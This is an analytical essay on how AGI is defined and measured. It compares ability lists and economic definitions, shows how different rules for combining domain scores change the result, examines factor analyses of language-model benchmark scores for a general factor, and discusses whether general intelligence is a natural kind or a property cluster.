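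The two lists also differ over what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would test a model together with its built-in tools, because people use it that way and outsiders often cannot separate the two. They accept the awkward consequence that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A recent result shows how much the surrounding software can affect a score. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar game-like environments, when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. Under the standard procedure, which removes that reasoning after every move, the same model scored 62.7%.

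### Lists of work

Other definitions use jobs instead of abilities. OpenAI's charter sets the standard at "most economically valuable work", so which tasks count depends on what the labor market pays for. The definition is also relevant to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

Whether a system outperforms people at "most" economically valuable work depends on how the work is measured. Suppose a system outperforms people at all office work but no physical work, and office work makes up 60% of an economy's wages but 40% of its working hours. The system is AGI if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours. The list of valuable work also changes with the economy. Software that writes excellent legal briefs covers hardly any of the valuable work where nearly everyone farms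 or mines, but far more of it in a modern city. Automation can also change which tasks make up most of the total value, because work tends to become cheaper once machines do it and then accounts for a smaller share.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject defining AGI by economic value because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. This is a good reason not to measure AGI by profit, but it doesn't apply to the charter's definition, since no iPhone outperforms people at most kinds of work. The definition's main weakness is how little it reveals about what a system lacks. Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks, but that figure doesn't measure the share of the economy's work it can do or explain why it failed the remaining tasks. Burnell and colleagues regard tests of real work and tests of separate faculties as complementary because the first predict economic effects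 and the second help explain failures.

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, defines a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI would have to recognize objects at a glance, and a one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short passage. A one-hour AGI would need to do well on problem sets and write articles. A one-month AGI would need to carry out projects such as building a large piece of software. This definition replaces a single threshold for AGI with a series of them, and it distinguishes a system that answers questions well from one that can do a long job unsupervised.

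The scheme works best if machines, like people, find longer tasks harder. They often do, since a long project offers more chances to go wrong and requires more memory. But machines can also succeed at long tasks and fail at shorter ones. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models of 2025 reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants work for hours, but did worse than most people on picture puzzles from an IQ test. If a system fails most one-minute tasks but completes most one-day tasks, no single value of t describes it. Ngo's definition also still refers to "most cognitive tasks", so someone has to specify which tasks these are and how much each counts.

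### How the scores combine

Turning a profile of abilities into an overall judgement requires a rule, and different rules can give very different answers. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) gives an illustrative profile for the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, each scored out of 100: knowledge 80, reading and writing 75, mathematics 70, reasoning 85, working memory 72, storage 45, retrieval 50, vision 68, hearing 60 and speed 90. The table applies five rules to this profile and to the same profile with storage set to zero.

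| Rule | Original profile | Storage cut to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights | 69.5 | 65.0 |
| Mean with Reynolds's weights | 71.3 | 68.2 |
| Highest mark reached in at least six domains | 70 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 68.0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 45 | 0 |

A system that can never remember anything new loses only 4.5 points under equal weights, so the total alone would not show that an entire ability was missing. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90% overall and zero for storage as suffering from "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

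Reynolds, who sees general intelligence as a cluster of mutually supporting abilities, objects to equal weights because a system without storage cannot build on experience. However, Reynolds's proposed weights make the problem worse. They are based largely on how closely each ability correlates with the general factor of intelligence in people, so reasoning gets 14% and storage only 7%, less than it would get under equal weights. Losing storage now lowers the score by 3.15 points. Reynolds calls the weights illustrative and admits that correlations in people are a substitute for evidence about which abilities depend on which. The storage example suggests that they are a poor substitute, because an ability can be indispensable even if differences in it reveal little about who is more intelligent.

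The third rule in the table is modelled on definitions that require a given level on "most" tasks, as Morris and colleagues' does. The loss does not change its result. The rule also shows that breadth and depth are less separate than a grid makes them look, because how broad a system is depends on how well it has to perform. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes Morris and colleagues' definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target threshold. With a threshold of 50, the original profile covers nine of the ten domains. It covers six at 70, three at 80 and one at 90.

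A minimum has the opposite fault, because it shows the missing ability but ignores everything else. A system with 45 in every domain would tie with the original profile, and so would one with 45 for storage and 100 for the other nine. Engineers could therefore improve a system greatly without changing its score. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a more flexible version, in which a system's worst result in each family of abilities must pass a threshold set for that family. The thresholds can be lower where a weakness does less harm, but somebody has to choose each one.

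In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) looks for a compromise. Changing an exponent turns an ordinary average into the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, and then into the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more. Fourati averages the results over this range. GPT-5's score drops from 58, its total in an earlier release of the scores, to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7. In a simulation, raising GPT-5's storage score from 0 to 30 increases its new overall score substantially, whereas an ordinary average would rise by three points.

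This captures something that a plain average misses, but the result depends on how the calculation handles zeros. The geometric mean of any profile that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero with a tiny positive number and reports a geometric mean of 16. If that number were a thousand times smaller, the geometric mean would be about 8, and the final score of 24 would also fall. Fourati also notes that 24 is close to GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles. This is weak support, since the percentage depends on how hard the test's designers made the puzzles.

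The choice of rule for combining domain scores matters less for the label "AGI" than for measuring progress toward it. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the label for a score of 100%, and a system can average 100% only by scoring 100% in every domain. Fourati's objection that a system could look general while failing completely at memory therefore applies to partial scores and to any lower cut-off. At Khoja's 95%, for instance, a system could qualify with only half the points in one domain. Different rules can also produce the same ranking. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains and higher in seven, so it ranks ahead under any weighted average with positive weights. The two tie, at zero, only if the weakest domain determines the whole score.

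If a person or another program in an office can do the tasks that a system fails, the system's average score across abilities is a fair guide to how useful it will be. If the system will be left to run alone for a year, its weakest ability is a better guide, because nothing else will be there to do the tasks it fails.

### Why these abilities?

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory can yield different lists. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes five domains from it. Four are cognitive and together make up half the score, and sensorimotor ability makes up the other half. A system without a body could therefore score at most 50% on this scale, but could score 100% on that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Smaller choices also change the score. In the version of the theory that Reynolds uses, storage and retrieval are one broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined them by averaging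 the two memory scores, and had weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%.

Burnell and colleagues also drop mathematics as a separate category and treat learning as a faculty of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score, but Burnell and colleagues do not count it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would measure it across all the tasks instead. Both lists are defensible, and it is hard to choose between them because nothing in either shows that the other is wrong.

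Human psychology offers a long tradition of test design and a list of abilities that nobody designed to make a particular machine look good or bad. But the statistics behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory identify abilities from differences between people. If all healthy adults can do something equally well, their scores do not vary, and no factor appears. Hendrycks and colleagues have to add some of this shared background by hand, such as knowing whether it takes longer to make a sandwich or to bake bread. Other parts may still be missing from the list because people have never needed to test one another for them.

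The list can also miss abilities that machines have and people lack. Burnell and colleagues expect that some parts of human cognition will prove irrelevant to artificial systems, and that these systems will have processes that humans lack. If scores stop at 100%, a system that reads a thousand pages in a minute scores no higher than a fast human reader.

A test may also measure different things in a person and a machine. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text descriptions. In another test, enlarging the puzzles without changing their logic sharply lowered models' scores, though a person would hardly notice the difference. Failures that look like poor reasoning may therefore come from poor vision, in which case one weakness lowers scores in several domains. Because of poor vision, GPT-5 loses six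 points in visual processing, three more in visual working memory and probably some in reasoning, so vision affects the total more than its official 10% weight suggests. The ten domains are based on how abilities separate in people, and only the test scores of many machines can show whether abilities separate the same way in machines.

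## Whether AI test scores reveal one underlying ability

Developers have released thousands of language models, and many have taken the same tests, so researchers can look in their scores for the pattern from which the psychologist Charles Spearman inferred g in 1904. Models that score well on one test do tend to score well on others, and the correlation is usually stronger than it is in people. This can happen for several reasons, only some of which involve a single ability.

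### How a general factor is found

The method starts with the correlation between scores on two tests, which is 1 if a person's score on one exactly predicts their score on the other and 0 if it doesn't help predict it. When every pair of tests in a set correlates positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. In people, the average correlation across a wide range of tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

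The next step is to find the first principal component, which is the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation between people. The second component captures the most of what remains, and so on. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human data. Factor analysis, a similar method, excludes the variation specific to each test, so it tends to give slightly lower percentages.

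The percentages are mostly another way of expressing the average correlation between tests, but they also depend on the number of tests. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r) / K of the variation. Twelve tests that correlate at 0.5 give 54%. Four tests with the same correlation give 63%, and even four unrelated tests give 25%. A high percentage from only a few tests is therefore weaker evidence of one underlying ability than it seems.

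Chance alone makes some components larger than others, so researchers also run a "parallel analysis", which compares the real components with those from random or shuffled scores. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of recent frontier models, the first component was 9.53 times the size of an average one. In random data, the first component would exceed 1.79 times the average only 5% of the time. The real first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, and no other component passed the test.

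A general factor describes differences between test takers, so a single system does not have one. A group of models can have a strong general factor even if they all fail most questions, as long as the models that do better on one test also do better on the others. Gignac and a colleague have nevertheless proposed defining AGI as this pattern of correlations rather than as a level of ability. AGI would then be a property of a group of models, and it could exist even if none of them could do a person's job.

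### Rival explanations of the human pattern

Spearman thought that a single cause, a kind of "mental energy", produced the correlations. Later psychologists looked for the cause in processing speed or in a particular network of brain regions. Krakauer separates any such cause from the statistical factor, which only summarizes the scores, much as a stock market index summarizes share prices without driving them.

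In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that overlap between tests could produce the correlations without a common cause. Suppose a mind has 1,000 small, unrelated skills, and each test depends equally on 500 of them, picked at random. Any two tests then share about 250 skills, half of what each one uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. The first component of twelve such tests would explain about 54% of the variance, well within the human range.

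According to a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities begin separately and help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more history, and knowing some history helps the child read harder books. After a few years the two abilities correlate, even if nothing connected them at the start.

All three theories predict a positive manifold, so finding one doesn't show which is right. The cause can also lie outside the test takers' abilities. Countries that win many Olympic medals in swimming tend to win many in athletics, partly because they have large populations and spend heavily on sport. This correlation doesn't show that swimming and running are the same ability.

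### What researchers have found in AI models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the scores of 29 language models released between 2020 and 2023 on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation, and the paper interprets them as comprehension, reasoning, and "language modeling", or skill at predicting the next word of a text. The statistical model fitted the data poorly, which is unsurprising with almost as many tasks as language models. The paper concludes that the capabilities of language models are not monolithic. But the factors correlate with one another, comprehension and reasoning at 0.51, and a more general factor could explain such correlations, as it does in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory.

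Ilić and Gignac used far more data, starting with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removing near-duplicates until 591 remained. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

The correlations are stronger than in people, but the tests used made that more likely. Nine of the 12 tests came from a single multiple-choice exam, MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects. None tested spatial ability, memory span or speed. Some also had thousands of questions, which reduces the random error that weakens correlations in human data. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. People's scores on purely verbal tests correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, so most of the gap between machines and people may come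 from the choice of tests.

Ilić and Gignac expected to find four abilities familiar from human psychology: reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge. That model failed because some of its estimates of variation were negative, which is impossible. A model with a single factor didn't fit well either. The model that did fit had a general factor, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the general factor is intelligence or "achievement", meaning skill gained by training on the material.

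Larger and more recent studies also find a dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed more than 4,000 open models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. They compared six possible factor structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Scores on the general factor rose steadily with model size. Scores on most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly changed, except on the one for broad academic knowledge.

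Even with a strong general factor, a leaderboard can be a poor guide to which models are best. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor, about 90% of the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from its top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The overall order is fairly stable, but the differences between leading models depend heavily on the particular tests and on how developers tuned their models.

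The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 39 benchmarks into one number for each model's general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, though it acknowledges that the description is incomplete. Because the method starts from this assumption, the index's existence is not evidence for a single ability. The fact that a model's number is a good guide to its scores on individual benchmarks is better evidence.

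Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for what the index misses. The first component of the benchmark data accounts for about half the variation. The second component, which is only borderline significant, separates models that are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. These results are somewhat uncertain because many models had not taken every test, and the analysis filled the gaps with estimates from similar models.

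Epoch AI also sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (One passage in Epoch's write-up swaps these figures, but its conclusion makes sense only in this order.) A model's score on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its coding scores almost as well as it predicts its scores on other mathematics benchmarks. If the categories corresponded to separate abilities that developed independently, the correlation between categories would be much lower.

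The number of factors also depends on how researchers express the scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed 19 reasoning and language tasks and at first found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Kearns then built a model that adjusted for each system's size and stretched the scoring scale near its two ends, so that a rise from 95% to 98% counted for more than a rise from 50% to 53%. This model produced two large factors instead, which accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns regards the original factor as a stand-in for size. But the stretched scores split in almost the same way, 41% and 37%, without the adjustment for size, so the change of scale probably caused most of the shift from one factor to two.

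### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, tracks the factor over time. Of the 39 models in the data, 19 had scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU, school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short programming problems (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores.

Much of this reflects progress over time. Release date alone explains between 47% and 72% of the variation on each benchmark, because later models are better at everything. Krakauer therefore subtracted the trend and compared each model's scores with those expected for its release date. The first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation, and the average correlation was 0.71. Five human tests with an average correlation of 0.5 would give only 60%. A model that is unusually good for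 its date at one thing therefore tends to be unusually good at the others too.

The paper's counts of benchmark pairs are inconsistent. It reports 28 positive correlations among six benchmarks in one passage and 15 among five in another, but six benchmarks make only 15 pairs and five make 10. The figure of 28 is correct for eight benchmarks, as in the paper's abstract. These errors don't affect the finding that all the correlations are positive, though the correlation between programming and a harder version of MMLU is only 0.04.

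Krakauer also divides the models into four periods, using the four benchmarks other than graduate-level science.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, the general factor peaked while every lab was taking the same approach, using larger models and more data. It then declined as labs began to specialize, for example in "reasoning" models that work through many steps before answering.

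The last period has only four models, far too few to show whether there is a general factor. Its first component explains 64% of the variance, but when Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models at random, the first component reached 64% about one time in twenty, and this would happen more often with four models. The 64% is compatible with a strong general factor and with none. Krakauer accepts that these data cannot confirm a second factor, and no second component passed parallel analysis in any group large enough to test. The paper also gives the size of the second component in the last period as 1.88, which must be wrong. The sizes of the components of four tests add up to four, so a first component of 64% leaves only 1.44 for all the others.

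The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is better supported but still uncertain. If seven models show a correlation of 0.8 between two tests, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.97. Models were also getting closer to full marks. Once most of them score above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are mainly noise, and correlations fall even if one ability underlies all the scores.

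The lowest average correlation, 0.43, is close to the human figure. Taken at face value, the decline would mean that AI models went from being much more uniform than people to being about as varied. The 79.4% in *One Capability or Many?*, which comes from newer models and other tests, gives no sign that the decline has continued.

After removing the general factor (the first component) from the five-benchmark scores, Krakauer finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer concludes that gains in knowledge come at the expense of programming. But removing the first component creates negative correlations by itself. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in that component, so each model is left with five remainders that add up to roughly zero. A model that is above its own average on one test must then be below it on another. Five equally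 variable remainders that sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, close to the reported figure.

The correlations that stay positive, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school mathematics and programming (0.53), are more informative. They suggest that some abilities group together, but not that a model has to get worse at one to get better at another. With only the time trend removed, even the least related pair, school mathematics and graduate-level science, correlates at 0.47.

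### Why models are unlike a sample of people

Unlike the people psychologists usually test, language models come from a population that changes quickly, and their developers design them to do well on the tests. These differences can strengthen or weaken the correlations between test scores.

Differences in model size and release date strengthen the correlations between test scores. Developers train later models with far more computing power, so a sample of models from 2019 to 2025 will show high correlations between almost any two tests. Epoch AI warns that the range of release dates greatly affects its own figures. A benchmark run only on recent models may correlate less strongly with the others simply because those models are closer together in ability.

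Kearns found that the average correlation across the 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after allowing for each model's size, measured by its number of adjustable values, or parameters. The lower figure is about the human level. But it isn't clear that one should make this adjustment. If larger models do better because size gives them a general ability, allowing for size removes part of what the study set out to measure.

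Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the leaderboard they studied are modified copies of a few base models, so 4,000 entries contain much less independent evidence than 4,000 people would. Even unrelated models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If that text contains a lot of both law and medicine, models that learn more of it will improve at both, even if the two subjects have nothing in common. Thomson's theory fits this case well, with passages of text in place of small mental skills.

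Companies also train with the popular benchmarks in mind and, as Kearns notes, may release only the models that did well in internal tests. Preparing for every test at once will raise the correlations between scores, while concentrating on a few tests will lower them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gives an example of the second effect. Models ranked quite differently on two mathematics benchmarks, but the rankings agreed much better after every model had the same preparation for the test. Some apparent specialization is therefore only familiarity with a particular kind of question. However, both tests were in mathematics, so the result doesn't show that equal preparation would make rankings in mathematics agree with rankings in, say, vision.

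The cause of the correlations doesn't matter for some purposes. If a newer model beats an older one on every test, it ranks higher whether its developers improved one ability or many. The cause matters more when comparing models of similar age, whose strengths differ, and when predicting performance on tasks that no benchmark covers.

### People and machines on the same scale

A general factor among machines could differ from the human one. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people, and compared their scores with those of small groups of human volunteers. In one test, Raven's matrices, the test taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. The others involved keeping track of tokens hidden in boxes, and noticing when an unstated rule for sorting cards has changed.

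People averaged about 43% on the matrices made of letters and symbols, and 81% on the picture version in an earlier study. The models tended to do better with text than with pictures. A scale that gives each person or machine one ability score and each test one difficulty cannot represent this, because the picture version would have to be both easier than the text version, for people, and harder, for the models. The two versions used different puzzles, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the box test shows a similar contrast. Adding a written description to the picture raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, while the format made no significant difference to people.

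Haznitrama and colleagues also compared the conditions that were hard for each model with those that were hard for people. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people about as closely as people resembled one another. For the other eight models, the correlation with the human pattern was near zero or negative. Two models can therefore have similar overall scores even if only one of them does poorly where a person would.

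The new tests also suggest that one factor can dominate ten standard benchmarks partly because those benchmarks leave out abilities that vary separately. Models' averages on all three new tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, as expected if there is a general factor. But their scores on the picture matrices alone correlated at only 0.09 with their standard-benchmark averages. Neither figure is precise, because so few models were tested.

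### One deep ability, or many that developers pay for separately

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers pay to improve them all.

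AI abilities have sometimes improved separately and sometimes together. AlphaGo became superhuman at Go without learning to do anything else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialized programs at one language task after another.

A training experiment would be the most direct way to tell the two worlds apart. Researchers could take identical copies of a model, train one only on mathematics and another, for just as long, on an even mixture of subjects, and then test both on law, programming and vision. In a deep world, the mathematics copy would improve in every subject, about as much as the mixed one. In a contingent world, it would improve only in mathematics and perhaps closely related subjects. If mutualism is right, gains in mathematics would help the model learn other subjects later, so researchers would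 see the benefit only after training it further on those subjects.

Comparisons of existing models give some evidence on transfer between skills. Hardy and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark, but lower on the one specific to a test of "soft reasoning" (drawing conclusions from long stories). In the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, instruction tuning had a correlation of 0.44 with reasoning and −0.50 with next-word prediction. In a purely deep world, no kind of training could raise one ability and lower another. But the tuned models in these studies differed from the others in many ways besides tuning, so the comparisons cannot show that tuning caused the differences.

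Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks that developers are unlikely to have trained for. Scores that still followed general capability would support the deep reading. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the sample of tests.

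Skills that developers neglect provide a similar test without a new benchmark. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became very good at it but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch counts this as a little evidence for the contingent world. It gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialized training data for particular industries, which would make little sense if any good training improved everything. Epoch admits that this isn't conclusive either, because specialized training could still carry over to other tasks.

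A broad common component with narrower skills on top fits the scores better than either fully independent abilities or a single ability. If every ability were independent, models that are better than others of their date at graduate-level science would not also tend to be better at programming, unless their developers had spent more on both. If there were only one ability, equally advanced models would not have the distinct strengths that Epoch and Hardy and colleagues report. But the common component could reflect a deep ability, a shared stock of training text or a large budget, and we cannot tell which from the size of the first component.

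The difference matters to somebody deciding whether to give a model a task that nobody has tested it on. In a deep world, a high overall score is a good sign however strange the task is, but in a contingent world it is a good sign only if the task resembles something that developers had a reason to train for. Progress would also depend more on money in a contingent world. Epoch expects that capabilities could keep improving across the board, but only while developers can afford to pay for each improvement.

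## Whether general intelligence is a real kind, a cluster or neither

Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it matches a division that exists in the world whether or not anyone finds it useful. Gold is the standard example. Every piece consists of atoms with 79 protons, which explains why all gold melts at the same temperature and resists rust. A chemist who discovers something new about one pure sample can expect it to hold for other pure samples. The category "weed" supports hardly any such predictions, because weeds are grouped together only because gardeners don't want them.

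If general intelligence is a natural kind, a machine that has it should also have abilities that nobody has tested, just as an untested lump of gold will melt at the usual temperature. If it isn't, people can still use the label "AGI", but they can infer little from it beyond the test results it was based on.

Serpico (2018), in *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, notes that a single trait that varies by degree, such as height, is unlikely to be a natural kind. Legg and Hutter's score could therefore be a good quantity without marking out a kind. A kind can also exist without a corresponding quantity. Tigers, for example, form a species, but no useful scale ranks animals by how tiger-like they are.

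### One underlying nature

People who think general intelligence has a single underlying nature usually start from the difference between humans and other animals, not from IQ. *General intelligence*, an online article about advanced AI, points out that bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees. Yet the same species can land a probe on Mars and prove Fermat's Last Theorem, although evolution cannot have selected for either ability.

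The article concludes that very different tasks have hidden parts in common. Captaining a ship, forging metal and fighting with a spear all involve combining small actions into larger plans and correcting movements while making them, though an ancient Greek would have seen little resemblance between the three. If human brains handle these shared parts better than chimpanzee brains, humans will be better at all three tasks without having evolved for any of them.

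This argument doesn't depend on g, which concerns differences between people. IQ scores explain little about what separates humans from chimpanzees, just as measuring which pigeons fly fastest would not explain how birds stay in the air. The article treats g as only minor evidence for general intelligence, so most doubts about what g is would not undermine its case.

It also answers the objection that no mind is completely general. Someone could scramble a long random string with a function that nobody can reverse, then write a tiny program that stores the original. That program would solve a puzzle that every other intelligence in the universe could not solve. Perfect generality is therefore impossible, but humans still learn far more subjects than chimpanzees do, and that difference needs an explanation.

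The argument shows convincingly that something needs explaining, but not that a single factor explains it. The article itself mentions new mental algorithms, improvements to old ones, bigger brains and other resources, and says nobody knows how many such factors there are. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* makes the much stronger claim that a system either is an AGI or isn't, "with nothing in-between", and that an AGI works in a qualitatively different way from anything less. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is poor evidence for this, because a series of small steps would have left the same gap once the intermediate species died out.

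*Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* includes a defender's account of what the world would be like without general intelligence. Animals would differ more in their mental abilities, and humans would be worse at applying what they know to new situations. These are predictions, but they are hard to test without an estimate of how much more or how much worse. The paper also includes the claim that nobody could clearly distinguish a weak AGI from a very capable system of the older type by its behavior alone. If so, confirming that generality is all or nothing would require looking inside a system and knowing what to look for.

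Another explanation of human achievements is culture. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that humans are distinctive because they copy one another accurately enough for knowledge to build up over generations. On this view, the "collective brain" adapts, rather than the individual mind. Lupyan makes the related point in *Scientific American* that high-school students now pass calculus, which no one could do a few hundred years ago, but this doesn't mean they are more intelligent than the adults of that time.

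Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn calculus. Human brains must have something that lets them learn from their culture, and it is fairly general, since it works for cooking as well as calculus. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests that the closest thing to a general intelligence module may be one for acquiring skills. This module would produce specialized modules for particular tasks, but would not be intelligent on its own. Learning could then be a single kind of thing even if the resulting skills had little in common.

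Humans are also the only known example of general intelligence. Bakshi accepts that this makes it hard to separate what any general intelligence needs from what humans happen to have. Bakshi lists 23 requirements, from connecting symbols to the world to coping with other agents' incentives, which belong to different sciences and cannot be reduced to one another. Bakshi concludes that no single advance in design could produce AGI. This doesn't follow, because one change can satisfy several requirements even if no science describes them all in the same terms. For example, a lighter engine makes a car both faster and cheaper to run, although physics deals with speed and economics with cost.

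### Clusters and the mechanisms behind them

Biologists cannot define a species as neatly as chemists define gold, because a tiger may lack stripes, claws or a leg and still be a tiger. In the 1990s the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that such categories are homeostatic property clusters. Their members share most of a group of properties, and causal mechanisms keep those properties together. Without such mechanisms, the group would be only an arbitrary list. In a species, the mechanisms include reproduction, common ancestry and adaptation to the same way of life. Hybrids show that the boundaries between species are fuzzy, but a zoologist who sees an unfamiliar tiger can still predict that it eats meat.

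Reynolds applies this idea to intelligence. Human abilities such as reasoning and memory tend to occur together, and when one is under strain, others can partly compensate. For example, someone whose working memory suffers under stress can ration their attention or rely on what they already know. Reynolds concludes that general intelligence consists of both the abilities and the mechanisms that keep them together. On this view, a machine that passed every test but lost its abilities after a small disturbance would not have general intelligence.

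Serpico had considered the same idea seven years earlier and came to doubt it. A cluster suits IQ better than a single essence does, because two people may have the same low score for different reasons, such as a head injury and poor schooling, and may fail different parts of the test. But a cluster needs a mechanism, and correlations between tests cannot show that g, the obvious candidate, causes anything. If it doesn't, Serpico argues, IQ reflects a "mere set of properties". Serpico compares looking for genes for general intelligence to looking for genes for escaping from predators. Some animals escape faster than others, but biologists would do better to study the separate traits that contribute to speed.

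Serpico's conclusion depends on g being the only plausible mechanism. But Boyd's theory also allows several mechanisms to work together, inside or outside the members of the kind. If mutualism is right and abilities help one another grow, that help could hold the cluster together. Serpico quotes psychologists who rightly observe that health has no genes of its own and no location in the body. Yet organs tend to stay well or decline together without any general health factor, because a failing heart damages the kidneys and failing kidneys damage the heart. Serpico's more lasting objection is that Boyd's theory doesn't explain how to find the mechanism in a particular case, so calling intelligence a cluster remains a hypothesis until someone finds the mechanism behind it.

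### Measuring whether a cluster holds together

Reynolds distinguishes three ways an ability can be central to a cluster. An ability has structural centrality if others depend on it, as knowledge depends on storing memories. An ability's impact centrality is how much weakening it impairs other abilities. Someone who lost half their reasoning ability would also get worse at mathematics and planning. Its stabilizing centrality is how much more reliable the whole system becomes when the ability improves, as when better retrieval reduces invented facts. An ability can be central in one way but not another. For instance, losing speed impairs almost everything, but extra speed doesn't make any ability last longer.

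Reynolds bases the proposed weights on correlations between people's test scores, partly because nobody could ethically disable a person's memory to see what else fails. Engineers can run that experiment on machines by adding noise to a system's memory or limiting its reasoning steps, then measuring every other ability. Unlike comparing the scores of different models, this would reveal which abilities support which.

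Reynolds also proposes three indices of stability, each running from 0 to 1.

| Index | Procedure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile stability | Test ten domains, then retest after a delay, with fewer tools or with reworded questions | (1 + r) / 2, where r is the average correlation between the old and new profiles | r = 0.8 gives 0.9 |
| Durable learning | Teach new material, then retest in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days | Average fraction of the first score that remains | 80%, then 60%, 40% and 20%, gives 0.5 |
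| Error correction | Allow five attempts at a hard task, with a little feedback | Fraction of the initial errors removed × (1 − share of the total change that was for the worse) | Errors of 80%, 60%, 70%, 40% and 20% give 0.75 × 0.875 = 0.66 |

The overall index is the geometric mean of the three scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.55, compared with an ordinary average of 0.67.

The profile index is more lenient than Reynolds suggests. If a disturbance reshuffles a system's strengths and weaknesses at random, the correlation will be about 0 and the index about 0.5. Reynolds describes 0.5 as only halfway to random and reserves "highly brittle" for scores below 0.3, which would require strengths to tend to become weaknesses and weaknesses strengths. The index also ignores uniform losses. A system whose scores all fall by half still gets 1, so Reynolds adds a separate measure of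 the average level.

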